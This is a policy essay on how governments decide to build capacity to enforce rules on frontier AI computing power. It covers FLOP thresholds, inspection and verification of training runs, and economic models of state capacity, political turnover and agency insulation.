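# How governments decide to build enforcement capacity for rules on frontier AI computing power

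## What does a government need in order to enforce rules on AI computing power?

Developers use computing power, or compute, to train AI models on data and then to run them for users. Both happen on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Several governments have attached legal duties or limits to the chips, the data centers or the amount of compute a developer uses. These rules mostly target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The rules work only if a government can check whether companies comply and act when they do not.

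Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the four as targets for regulation and rates compute the easiest to govern. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and civil liberties limit how far a government can control skilled people. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and look up their speed, and whoever holds them can keep others from using them, by cutting the power if necessary. Large clusters also draw so much power that they are hard to overlook, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML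 of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce the fast memory.

The authors based the ratings on their own judgement, and they concede that compute rules have considerable limits. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it did, so the rules control a model's development better than its later use. Small specialised models with dangerous abilities may escape the rules altogether.

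### Three kinds of compute rule

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted over a dozen countries to which the United States controlled exports of high-end AI chips, and noted that the controls affected harmless uses as well as military ones. To enforce them, an agency has to know where chips end up and who has them.

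Reporting and safety duties depend on the size of a training run. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which makes it a model "with systemic risk" and brings extra duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still includes this threshold. The European Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also designate models that fall below it.

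California set its threshold ten times higher. Its SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law covers foundation models (broad models that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The legislators acknowledged in their findings, included in the text at ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Under either law, the regulator has to learn how much computation went into a particular model, which the developer knows but outsiders can only estimate.

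International limits on training exist only as proposals. The strictest of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit DeepSeek-R1 exceeded at roughly 4 × 10^24, and monitor training from 10^22 upwards. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Other proposals set the ban as high as 10^27, a thousand times higher. Under any of these limits, officials would have to look for chips in other states, whose governments may themselves be hiding them.

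### Rule, authority, capacity and will

To enforce rules on AI computing power, a government needs legal authority, enforcement capacity and will, in addition to the rules themselves. A rule sets out what a developer or chip seller must do. Legal authority entitles officials to check compliance and punish violations. Enforcement capacity is the staff, tools, information and working legal powers that the state uses to do this. Will is the decision to use them against a particular company or country, even if the government loses money, trade or goodwill as a result.

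The threshold in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act is a rule, but the authority to enforce it comes from other provisions. In the AI Act Service Desk's edition, *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and information from model providers, *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself, with outside experts and access down to the source code, and *Article 93* lets it request measures to bring a provider into compliance. The Commission also needed an implementing regulation, now on EUR-Lex, to set the procedures for evaluations and fines. The draft, as described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, provided for access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission would still need engineers who can interpret the weights.

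Political will is harder to observe. If a regulator brings no cases, an outsider cannot easily tell whether companies are complying, whether the staff lack the means to catch them, or whether someone more senior prefers not to act. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, concluded that the main constraint was "political, not technological". That seems right for a government asking its own companies for records, but it is too optimistic for checking whether a determined rival state is complying, because much of the technology for that does not yet work.

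### What the capacity consists of

Inspection is the most familiar part of enforcement. If a company declares 20,000 chips in a building, inspectors count the chips in the racks and compare the total with the declaration. They also have to check that no chips are hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows two practices for this from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate: tamper-evident cameras, which would show whether anyone moves chips out between visits, and a check of the building's design for hidden rooms. To carry out inspections, a government needs trained people, a right of entry and an inventory to check against. A correct count establishes what chips the company has, but not what they have been used for.

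Technical verification takes up that question, and Baker and colleagues divide it according to where a violation could hide.

A developer might declare a smaller training run than it carried out, or honestly declare a run that breaks the rules. One way to check a declaration is to repeat part of the declared training on separate computers and see whether the results match.

A developer might also use chips that the regulator knows about for work it doesn't declare. To detect this, verifiers use the cluster's chips and power draw to estimate how much work it could have done, then subtract the declared workloads. The developer would need to explain a large remainder or an implausible entry, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

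Finally, some sites may go entirely undeclared, and small ones are harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to locate facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could name the company that owned 15.7 million of the chips. A program that recognises data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. Cooling is the main reason. A data center with 10,000 chips needs large, conspicuous cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

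The 10-megawatt threshold is based on one open study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberately concealed sites will be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Finding a building also does not reveal what is in it. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

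All these checks have to work at once, because a cheat will pick the weakest. Baker and colleagues say the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check will catch it. A ministry that can audit declared runs perfectly but cannot find hidden sites will mostly catch people who are honest or careless.

Finally, a government needs legal authority, starting with the power to request information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of EU enforcement, because officials cannot otherwise judge whether a provider meets its duties. A provider that stays silent or misleads them faces a fine. The law must also settle whether the customer or the cloud company is liable when a customer trains an illegal model on rented chips. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this through reporting duties, so that a cloud company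 shares liability if it fails to report what it could reasonably have noticed. They also mention that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. A similar presumption would make violations considerably easier to prove, but a domestic court may not accept it without a clear statute. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to object on grounds of trade secrets and privacy, and the government will have to answer those objections before it can enforce a penalty.

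### A suspected training run, from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a country requires developers to report every training run above 10^25 FLOP. An employee of a cloud company tells the regulator that one customer has occupied 10,000 H100s for 60 days, but the regulator has no report on file.

An engineer can test the tip on the back of an envelope:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

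An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. If the run used 40% of that, the cluster performed about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. It would have crossed the threshold after 29 days and reached about 2 × 10^25 operations after 60. At 15%, the total after 60 days would be just under 8 × 10^24, which is not a violation. The chips may also have been serving users instead of training a model. The tip is therefore enough to justify an investigation, but it does not prove a violation.

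The table covers the rest of the case. Its last column is inference, except for the entry on workload checks, which draws on Baker and colleagues and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

| Step | Information | Staff | Legal power | Can money buy it quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tip | The employee's account, satellite images, electricity use | Analysts, one engineer | Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for the most part |
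| Get the records | Contracts, bills and usage logs from the cloud company and its customer | Investigators, lawyers | Power to compel answers and fine false ones | Staff yes; the power needs a statute |
| Inspect the site | Chip inventory, floor plan | Inspectors who know data centers | Right of entry | Only after recruitment and training; entry needs a statute |
| Check the workload | Training code, data, saved versions of the model, power readings | Machine-learning engineers with secure computers | Access to the model and its code | In part; tamper-resistant tools need years of research |
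| Prove and penalise | Evidence that ties the run to a company | Litigators, expert witnesses | Fines, orders, a procedure that survives appeal | Lawyers yes; procedure and precedent no |

Suppose the records confirm the 10,000 chips and the 60 days, but the customer says it was running chemistry simulations. The regulator cannot refute this from the bills. It needs the code and somebody who can rerun a sample and check whether the power readings fit. The result may well be ambiguous, for instance because the customer has deleted the intermediate files. Baker and colleagues list responses for such cases, from least to most burdensome: asking for clarification, investigating more narrowly, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary pause of the cluster, and imposing a partial penalty. For each step up, the regulator needs a firmer legal basis and more willingness to be wrong in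 public.

The hypothetical regulator was lucky to have an informant and a large site to find. A customer with 1,000 chips would have needed about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, in a building that satellite image analysts would probably have overlooked. The same customer would have reached a limit of 10^24 FLOP in only a month. Regulators therefore have to search much more when thresholds are lower, besides having more developers to cover.

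How fast a government can put all this together depends on which part it lacks. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation because they use existing people and methods. Cloud companies already keep some of the records. But devices that monitor chips from outside, and on-chip mechanisms that report or limit how a chip is used, will probably remain open to evasion until researchers solve several hard problems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief reports that experts could not agree on whether rival states could ever rely on such hardware. Optimists estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible.

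New institutions can take longer still. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the Eisenhower speech that started serious talks; the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency then took three more years to negotiate and another to enter into force. A government that starts paying for enforcement only after a violation can hire analysts and buy satellite images in time to respond, but it won't have an inspectorate, tested hardware or settled procedures unless an earlier government paid for them.

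## When does a government gain by investing in enforcement?

A government that pays for an inspectorate years ahead does not know which party will run it or how badly the country will need it. In *The Origins of State Capacity*, the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson developed a theory around this uncertainty to explain why some governments build up state capacity, the ability to carry out what they have decided, while others leave it weak. They studied tax offices and courts, not AI.

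Besley and Persson started from the sociologist Charles Tilly's thesis that European states grew strong because their rulers had to pay for armies. *Pillars of Prosperity* (Besley and Persson 2010) quotes his line that "war made the state and the state made war". The dates of several tax reforms fit this thesis. Britain introduced its first income tax in the budget of 1798, under pressure from the war with France. The United States followed in 1861, during the Civil War, and Sweden expanded its income tax in 1903 to spend more on its military. Besley and Persson think war has this effect because defence against invasion is a common interest, meaning that every group likely to hold power values it. If they are right, another danger could also strengthen the state, as long as rival parties all want protection from it.

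### A bet on who will govern

*Fragile States and Development Policy* (Besley and Persson, 2011) uses a simplified version of the model, with two periods and a population split into two equal groups, one in government and the other in opposition. In the first period, the government collects taxes and decides how to spend them. It can buy public goods, such as defence, which benefit both groups alike; hand out cash, mostly to its own supporters; or build capacity for the second period. This capacity can be fiscal, meaning the share of people's income that the state is able to tax, or legal, meaning the courts, judges and registers that enforce contracts and so raise incomes.

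Before the second period, the opposition takes power with probability γ, which measures political turnover. The country also learns whether it faces a common need, such as a threat of invasion. This need arises with probability φ, and a unit of public money spent on it is then worth α units of private income. Whichever group governs in the second period inherits the capacity and spends the revenue it yields. That group cannot tax beyond the limit the first government set, because it has no time left to build more capacity.

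Political institutions limit how far a government can favour its own side. When it hands out cash, its opponents must get at least a share θ, between zero and one half. Institutions with a high θ are cohesive, meaning they make whoever governs share the benefits of state power with opponents. Besley and Persson have in mind checks on the executive, and electoral systems that give the losing side a voice. If θ is 0.1, opponents get 10 of every 100 units. Each group is half the population, so when the government hands out one unit per inhabitant, each supporter gets 1.8 and each opponent 0.2.

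### The investment condition

A unit of tax revenue costs people a unit of private income. The first government therefore invests in the capacity to tax if it expects the extra revenue to be worth more than that to its own group:

φα + (1 − φ)[(1 − γ)2(1 − θ) + γ2θ] > 1

The term φα covers the case in which the common need arises. Both groups then want the money spent on it, so γ does not matter. The rest of the expression covers the case in which the need does not arise and the government hands out revenue as cash. A group still in power then gets 2(1 − θ) per head, and a group that has lost power gets 2θ. Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, derive the same expression in a slightly different arrangement, with θ as the weight a government gives its opponents' welfare.

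The condition applies only if governments prefer cash to public goods in quiet times. According to *Pillars of Prosperity*, a set of lectures (Persson 2011), they do so when the ordinary value of public goods is below 2(1 − θ), the value of cash to the governing group. If θ is 0.1, the threshold is 1.8. Above the threshold, every government spends its revenue on public goods, and the first government invests whatever its chances of staying in office.

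The table shows some illustrative cases, all with α at 2.5.

| Chance of a common need (φ) | Chance of losing power (γ) | Opponents' share (θ) | Value of a unit of revenue | Does the government invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.51 | Yes |
| 0.2 | Any | 0.5 | 1.30 | Yes |

For the government that does not invest, the common need contributes 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5. In quiet times the group can expect 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.52 per unit of revenue. Quiet times have a probability of 0.8, so they add 0.42. The total is 0.92, which is less than 1, because a tax office built by this government would mostly be used by its opponents against its own supporters.

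Fairly small changes would reverse the decision. With the other values fixed, the government would invest if its chance of losing power fell below about 0.73, or if the chance of a common need rose above about 0.24. It would also invest if the institutions guaranteed it about 19% of the cash in opposition instead of 10%. If they guaranteed 50%, both groups would get the same amount whoever governed, so the chance of losing power would not affect the decision.

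Turnover stops investment altogether only when it is high. If a group's chance of losing power is one half or less, the expression in square brackets is at least 1, and the condition holds for any θ as long as α is greater than 1. A party in a two-party system with regular alternation can expect to govern about half the time in the long run, so by this arithmetic it would still build a tax office. The model predicts no investment by governments that expect to be out of power most of the time and to fare badly while they are.

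Cohesive institutions do not always encourage investment, either. In the first row of the table, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the value from 1.68 to 1.30, because a secure government would have to share cash it expects to keep. Besley and Persson therefore claim that inclusive institutions increase investment only where the chance of losing power is at least one half.

The condition determines whether a government builds anything. How much it builds depends on the size of the economy, the cost of construction and what else it could do with the money now. A government already fighting a war has urgent uses for every unit of revenue, so it invests less in future capacity. In the first row of the table, with income set at 1, a government in quiet times would keep building until the last unit of fiscal capacity cost 0.38. In the middle of a crisis, when public money is worth 2.5, it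 would stop at 0.27. A government therefore has the strongest incentive to build in a quiet period before a crisis it considers likely.

A government is more likely to invest if the common need is probable and serious, if it expects to stay in office, if the rules would protect it in opposition, and if capacity is cheap to build. The same reasoning suggests other factors that Besley and Persson did not model. Staff and tools with a second use would be worth something even when the common need does not arise. Foreign governments could penalize a government for having no capacity, or pay for part of it. And α is the value the government places on the common need, which may be well below its value to the public if the people who would benefit never press for it.

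### Three kinds of state

Besley and Persson use these conditions to distinguish three kinds of state. In a common-interest state, public goods are valuable enough, or institutions cohesive enough, that every government spends its revenue on public goods. All governments invest, whatever their chances of re-election. In a redistributive state, governments hand out cash in quiet times, but the investment condition still holds, so they build capacity, partly to enrich their own supporters. In a weak state, governments would hand out cash and the investment condition fails, so none of them invests in fiscal capacity, and legal capacity grows more slowly than in the other two.

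The first two rows of the table describe the same country, which is a redistributive state when its governments are secure and a weak state when they are likely to lose power. A regime that expects to stay in power has selfish reasons to build a large tax office, so having one is poor evidence of public spirit. Besley and Persson find cases in which such a regime builds more capacity than a planner who valued both groups equally would.

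No real state fits any of the three types perfectly, according to *Development clusters*, a research brief from the Swedish think tank SNS. But the same types still emerge under some changes to the model. *Weak states and steady states* (Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson, 2013) replaces the two periods with a dynamic model in which fiscal capacity evolves over time, and finds the same three types in the long run. *Online Appendix for Weak States And Steady States* (Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson, 2012) finds them again when people can evade taxes and taxation distorts the economy.

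The model also explains why countries with effective tax offices tend to have effective courts. Better courts raise incomes, so the same tax rate brings in more money and the tax office becomes more valuable. A larger tax office collects more of the extra income that courts generate, which gives the government a stronger reason to invest in courts. The two investments reinforce each other as long as a unit of revenue is worth more than 1 to the government. Besley and Persson also mention in passing that good auditing helps both lenders and tax officials, but they leave this more practical connection out of the model.

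A government sometimes has reason to invest more in courts than in a tax office. In a weak state, it may still pay for some courts because they raise its supporters' incomes even after it has lost power, whereas a tax office controlled by its opponents would take money from those supporters. A governing group that owns much of the country's productive wealth also has reason to prefer strong courts and a small tax office, since it would pay a large part of any tax.

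### Did war build states?

To test the role of common interests, Besley and Persson used past wars as a sign of past demand for public goods. For each country, they calculated the share of years between 1816 (or independence, if later) and 1975 spent fighting an external war, which averaged 3%. They then tested whether countries with more years of war had stronger legal and tax systems in later decades, holding constant legal traditions and years of democracy. The table gives the results for war and for parliamentary democracy, with standard errors in brackets. All measures run from 0 to 1.

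| Measure of capacity | Countries | Share of years at war | Share of years as a parliamentary democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private credit relative to GDP | 93 | 0.510 (0.143) | 0.001 (0.063) |
| Access to credit | 122 | 0.647 (0.191) | 0.145 (0.114) |
| Investor protection | 120 | 0.029 (0.209) | 0.339 (0.137) |
| Protection of property, expert index | 115 | 0.576 (0.170) | 0.112 (0.061) |
| Tax revenue from sources other than trade | 103 | 0.762 (0.250) | 0.031 (0.083) |
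| Tax revenue from neither trade nor indirect taxes | 103 | 0.598 (0.241) | 0.122 (0.103) |
| Income taxes relative to GDP | 103 | 0.579 (0.220) | 0.212 (0.078) |
| All taxes relative to GDP | 103 | 0.555 (0.162) | 0.160 (0.068) |

More time at war is associated with greater capacity on seven of the eight measures, but the association is modest for most countries. For a country that was independent throughout, 16 more years of war in 160, or ten percentage points, are associated with an increase of about 0.056 in total taxes on the 0-to-1 scale. Besley and Persson call both war and parliamentary democracy remarkably stable predictors. This is fair for war but generous for parliamentary democracy, whose coefficient is more than twice its standard error on only three measures.

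Besley and Persson describe their results as preliminary and do not claim to have shown that war caused states to build capacity. Capacity may instead have led to war, since a state with an effective tax office can afford more wars. They found similar results when they counted only wars up to 1900, long before the period in which they measured capacity. This is weaker evidence against reverse causation than it seems, because capacity changes slowly and many countries with strong tax systems in 1975 may already have had comparatively strong ones a century earlier.

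A few countries with many wars, such as France and Britain, could also have produced the result by themselves. Besley and Persson therefore replaced the share of years at war with whether a country had been at war at all, and the association remained. But some of the correlations weakened when they compared countries only with others in the same region. Much of the pattern therefore comes from the contrast between Western Europe, which had many external wars, and regions such as Africa, which had few and differ from Western Europe in many other ways. In the 2010 lectures, Besley and Persson held the continent constant and still found more capacity in countries with more external war.

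A more serious problem is that the data include only countries that still exist. War may have destroyed the states that could not raise money, leaving only the strong ones in the data. If so, the correlation would reflect selection and would be weak evidence of whether a particular government responds to danger by building capacity. Besley and Persson acknowledge this bias but do not correct for it.

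Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015) models state-building in early modern Europe. In the model, the threat of war encourages a ruler to build a tax system only if money wins wars. The threat held state-building back until expensive armies and fortifications made finance decisive. After that, internally cohesive states invested, while divided ones stopped competing and fell behind. Gennaioli and Voth found the model consistent with both the pattern of state-building and the importance of money for victory in 374 battles.

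In their account, selection and incentives can work together. The account also qualifies Tilly's thesis, since a common danger is a reason to invest only if the government believes the investment will protect the country. For AI, the technical limits of verification are therefore also a political matter. A finance ministry that doubts whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run has little reason to pay for them, however seriously it takes the risk.

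Whether a government gains by investing in enforcement also depends on the type of conflict it faces. *Pillars of Prosperity* distinguishes external war, which can create a common interest, from civil war and repression, in which one group uses force against another. Internal conflict makes each side more afraid of what the other would do with a strong state. A danger that one party thinks the other invented would hardly create a common interest.

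### The evidence on turnover

The cross-country comparison does not test the role of turnover. Besley and Persson expected stability to matter most where institutions give opponents little protection, but they knew of no systematic evidence on this and offered a historical case instead. The Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Britain's Parliament, and the Whig party dominated it from 1715 to 1759. Over this period, taxes rose from 16% to 20% of GDP, and Britain built the administration to collect excises (taxes on domestic goods). By 1803–1812, during the Napoleonic wars, the government could raise 36% of GDP.

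The case fits more than one part of the theory. In his lectures, Persson interprets the same history as a combination of more cohesive institutions and lower turnover, along with more independent and better-paid judges. Britain also had wars to pay for. One country's history cannot show how much of the growth was due to the Whigs' security in office.

A further weakness is that the basic model treats γ as fixed, so governments cannot change their chances of staying in power, although real governments put much effort into doing so. In *Fragile States and Development Policy*, Besley and Persson let both groups pay for armed force. The government uses public money, and the opposition has to raise its own. Both have more reason to fight when there is more money to capture from the state and when wages are low, because soldiers give up wages to fight. If there is little to capture, neither side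 fights. If there is more, only the government uses force, which Besley and Persson call repression. Beyond a certain point, the opposition fights back and civil war follows.

Turnover then results from the same conditions that shape investment. Cohesive institutions, or a common need that is almost certain to arise, remove both the reason to fight and the fear of investing. Repression makes the government more likely to survive, and so more willing to build fiscal capacity for its own use.

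This answers the objection for countries where groups compete by force, but not for a democracy in which a new inspectorate might itself win or lose votes, or attract donations to the opposing party. Theorists also disagree about the direction of the effect, and some expect turnover to encourage investment under certain conditions. The evidence for the common-interest part of the theory is correlational but broad. For the turnover part, Besley and Persson offer a consistent argument and one good anecdote.

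### From a tax office to an AI regulator

Besley and Persson's 2009 definition of state capacity includes the power to regulate markets, but their models cover only taxation and contract enforcement. Applying the theory to rules on AI computing power requires several assumptions that they did not make.

The most important difference is what the capacity produces when no common need arises. A tax office still raises money that a government can give to its supporters, while an AI inspectorate produces little except fines. Suppose that inspections impose one unit of cost on companies whether or not a dangerous training run ever occurs, and that the governing party gets nothing else out of them. The cash terms then drop out of the formula, leaving φα > 1. With α at 2.5, the chance of a common need, φ, would have to exceed 0.4. The secure government in the first row of the table would therefore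 not build an AI inspectorate, although it would build a tax office.

The requirement is lower if inspectors can stand by at little cost until a danger appears. The government would then compare the cost of building and maintaining the inspectorate with φ(α − 1), the expected gain from using it only when needed, which is 0.3 when φ is 0.2. In either case, the decision depends much more heavily on how likely and how serious politicians think the danger is. Politicians also lose the selfish motive that leads redistributive states to build large tax offices.

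The model also assumes that both groups will use the capacity when the common need arises. A future government might disagree that there is a need, or might decide not to act against a company it depends on. The chance of losing power would then affect the decision to invest, even if the capacity were purely protective. Suppose φ is 0.5, so φα is 1.25 and the government would invest. If its opponents have an 80% chance of taking over and would use the inspectorate only half the time, the expected value falls to 1.25 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.75, and the government would not invest. The theory therefore supports investment in AI enforcement only to the extent that rival parties agree on its purpose.

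In the model, the first small piece of capacity costs almost nothing, so any value above 1 leads to some investment. But an inspectorate needs a minimum of engineers, secure computers and legal powers before it can check a single large training run, so a government that judges the benefit to be only slightly above the cost may build nothing. The original model also assumes that capacity never wears out. The 2010 lectures allow it to lose value over time, and a tool for inspecting AI chips may lose value much faster than a land register.

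The size of the regulated industry should also matter. In the model, richer countries invest more in tax collection because the same tax office collects more there. By analogy, a country with many data centers has more to gain from data center inspectors than a country with none. This holds only if the government sees the industry as something to supervise. If data center owners belong to the governing coalition, they resemble the wealthy rulers who wanted good courts and a small tax office.

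Finally, Besley and Persson rule out expropriation by the government. Companies will not assume this of a regulator with access to their code and model weights, and opposition parties may fear that officials would inspect the opposition's allies more often. Opponents who take power could use such a selective inspectorate as they could a tax office, so a government that expects to lose power has reason not to build one. An inspectorate that must apply the same checks to every company is more like a court, which both groups value whoever governs. Judicial review of inspections, or opposition seats on the regulator's board, would have the same effect as a high θ in the model.

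## Does frequent change of government discourage this investment?

Theorists disagree about how a government behaves when it expects to lose office. A rival may inherit whatever the government builds and misuse it or close it down.

Besley and Persson assume that the government can only respond by building less. Besley and colleagues call the outcome a political failure. Both groups would be better off with a stronger tax office and a limit on how much cash the winner can give its own side. But neither can commit to respecting that limit once in office, so the state stays weak.

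The opposite prediction is that a government expecting to lose office has more reason to build capacity than a secure one. It adds the premise that a government can put capacity beyond its successor's control by writing an agency's duties into a statute, protecting officials from dismissal or letting judges settle disputes. A government that expects to stay in power would only constrain itself by doing this, but one that expects to lose would give up control it would soon lose anyway and constrain its rival. Which prediction is right depends largely on how well such measures bind later governments.

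### Parties that gave up patronage

Civil service reform is a good test because the governing party gives up the valuable power to fill public jobs with its supporters, who then campaign for it. After reform, the government hires officials on merit, and they keep their jobs when another party takes office.

In *Elections and Reform*, Ting, Snyder and colleagues (2012) modelled two parties that compete in an endless series of elections. Each candidate cares about winning and about the next two candidates of the same party. The winner has to use the existing personnel system but chooses which one to leave behind. A spoils system brings in more votes the longer the same party has run it. A party therefore keeps the system if it expects to win, and abolishes it if it expects to lose, so that its rival cannot use it. For one set of parameter values, the chance of reform is 30% in an evenly divided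 district and 47% in one that leans towards the opposition.

In the model, nobody can reverse a reform. When Ting and colleagues dropped this assumption, parties with poor electoral prospects still introduced a civil service, but later governments often restored the spoils system. Lasting reform then needed some other support, such as voters who valued it.

The evidence comes from the American states, only nine of which had a general civil service law by 1936. Most did not pass one until after 1950. Ting and colleagues looked at states where one party had dominated the legislature. They measured that party's underlying support by its share of the presidential vote, which state patronage was less likely to inflate. This share fell from about 58% to 54% in the twenty years before reform. In 122 cities, support for the dominant party dropped sharply in the last six years before reform. These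 are averages over time, without a comparison group of similar states that kept patronage, so some other change may have driven both trends.

The reversals are more persuasive because the same states adopted the reform and then weakened it. Arkansas and New Mexico repealed their first laws within two years, and Connecticut and Louisiana within eight. Michigan removed most of its law's force and later restored it, Tennessee's governor granted broad exemptions, and the Kansas legislature kept the law but refused to fund it. In all seven states, one party was dominant when the reform was weakened, and that party's underlying support was on average almost ten percentage points higher than when the reform was introduced. Parties apparently accepted limits on their own power when they felt threatened, then loosened those limits once they felt safe.

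Barbara Geddes proposed a different mechanism in *A Game Theoretic Model of Reform in Latin American Democracies* (1991). She argued that legislators are more likely to pass reform when the strongest parties have similar amounts of patronage, because each then gives up the same amount and none falls behind. She expected further reforms where the parties' electoral weights stayed even and stable, and found the history of several Latin American democracies consistent with this. According to the publisher of *Politician's Dilemma*, her work on Brazil between 1930 and 1964 shows the benefit of reform, as agencies were more effective when they recruited on merit and were protected from partisan pressure. The balance between parties that she describes can last through many changes of government.

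*Rebuilding Leviathan* (Anna Grzymala-Busse, 2007) compared nine post-communist democracies. In countries such as Hungary and Poland, governing parties faced critical opponents who could plausibly replace them, and they set up auditors, market regulators and civil service rules earlier. Governments in countries such as the Czech Republic and Slovakia faced weaker competition at first and built these institutions later. Opposition parties influenced governments both by monitoring them and by threatening to replace them. This pressure mattered more than how often power actually changed hands.

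In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg compared Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, and argued that politicians who may lose the next election want a strong court as insurance, so that they can still bring challenges when out of power. South Korea's rival factions were evenly matched when they negotiated the 1987 constitution, and they created a strong constitutional court. In Taiwan, where one party dominated, the court was more constrained at first. The theory fits courts more easily than it fits an inspectorate for AI data centers. Courts need few staff and little equipment, and every party can imagine needing one. An inspectorate needs far more money and expertise, and a party that loses an election may have no use for it.

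### The price of insulation

An agency protected from politicians is also harder to run well. This problem is central to the political scientist Terry Moe's theory of American bureaucracy. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) summarises and criticises the theory. In Moe's account, the group that wins power can design an agency but "does not own what it creates". It therefore writes detailed mandates, prescribes rigid procedures, relies on professionals who will defend their autonomy, and gives courts a larger role. These measures make the agency more likely to survive after the group loses power, but less able to adapt.

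Opponents also help design the agency. Moe's example is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which labour unions wanted and business opposed. The unions had to make structural concessions, including a separate research institute, and Moe thought these crippled the agency. A single statute can therefore contain provisions from supporters who want the agency to last and from opponents who want it to fail.

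Rui de Figueiredo objected that Moe treated uncertainty as a constant and picked groups that rarely held power, such as environmentalists and consumers. In his model, two groups alternate in power at random. Each group values its programme at 1 when that programme runs alone and at β when both groups' programmes run. A group can insulate its programme, which then survives every change of government but delivers only a fraction α of its value.

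Suppose β is 0.6, α is 0.7, and a weaker group governs 20% of the time while a stronger group governs 80%. A programme that is not insulated ends when the government changes. The weaker group gets a long-run average of 0.48 per term if it insulates its programme and 0.20 if it does not, so it insulates. The stronger group, facing a rival programme that it cannot remove, gets 0.42 with insulation and 0.48 without, so it keeps its own programme flexible and accepts occasional interruptions.

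If both groups are equally likely to govern, they are more likely to make the same choice, which may be to insulate their policies or not, depending on the drawbacks. Groups that seldom govern therefore insulate more readily than groups that alternate regularly in power. For AI, this suggests that advocates of strict rules who win a brief period of influence would write detailed statutes. But a compute threshold fixed in a statute could soon be out of date unless officials can amend it, as they can in the EU.

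Regular alternation can also protect capacity without insulation. If a group leaves its rival's programme alone, and the rival does the same, it gets β in every term. If it scraps the programme, it gets 1 now, but in later terms it gets 1 only when it governs. If each term is worth 90% as much as the one before, two evenly matched groups cooperate as long as β is at least 0.55. A group that expects to govern 80% of the time cooperates only if β is at least 0.82, because retaliation would do it little harm. De Figueiredo's published version of 2002 limits this result to systems with few veto points, meaning few institutions that can block a new law. The British parliament is closer to that description than the US Congress.

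In the model, frequent change of government is therefore more favourable to investment than either of the opposing predictions suggests. But this requires both sides to gain something from leaving the other's work in place. A party that regards an AI inspectorate as harmful gains nothing by sparing it, unless the party has a programme of its own to protect.

### How long do protected agencies last?

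The next majority can undo a policy's statutory protection by passing another statute. This is difficult in the United States, where both chambers and usually the president have to agree. It is much easier in a two-party parliamentary system, so governments there have to protect policies in other ways, such as by spreading benefits widely or organising the people who gain.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, studied how long 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 lasted. By the end of 1997, 250 of them no longer existed in their original form. The table gives his main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last column converts each estimate into a multiple of an agency's typical lifetime.

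| Feature of the agency | Estimate | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not executive action | 0.49 (0.18) | 1.6 |
| Excluded from the president's power to reorganise | 2.45 (0.77) | 11.6 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 (0.52) | 4.1 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 0.43 (0.33) | 1.5 |
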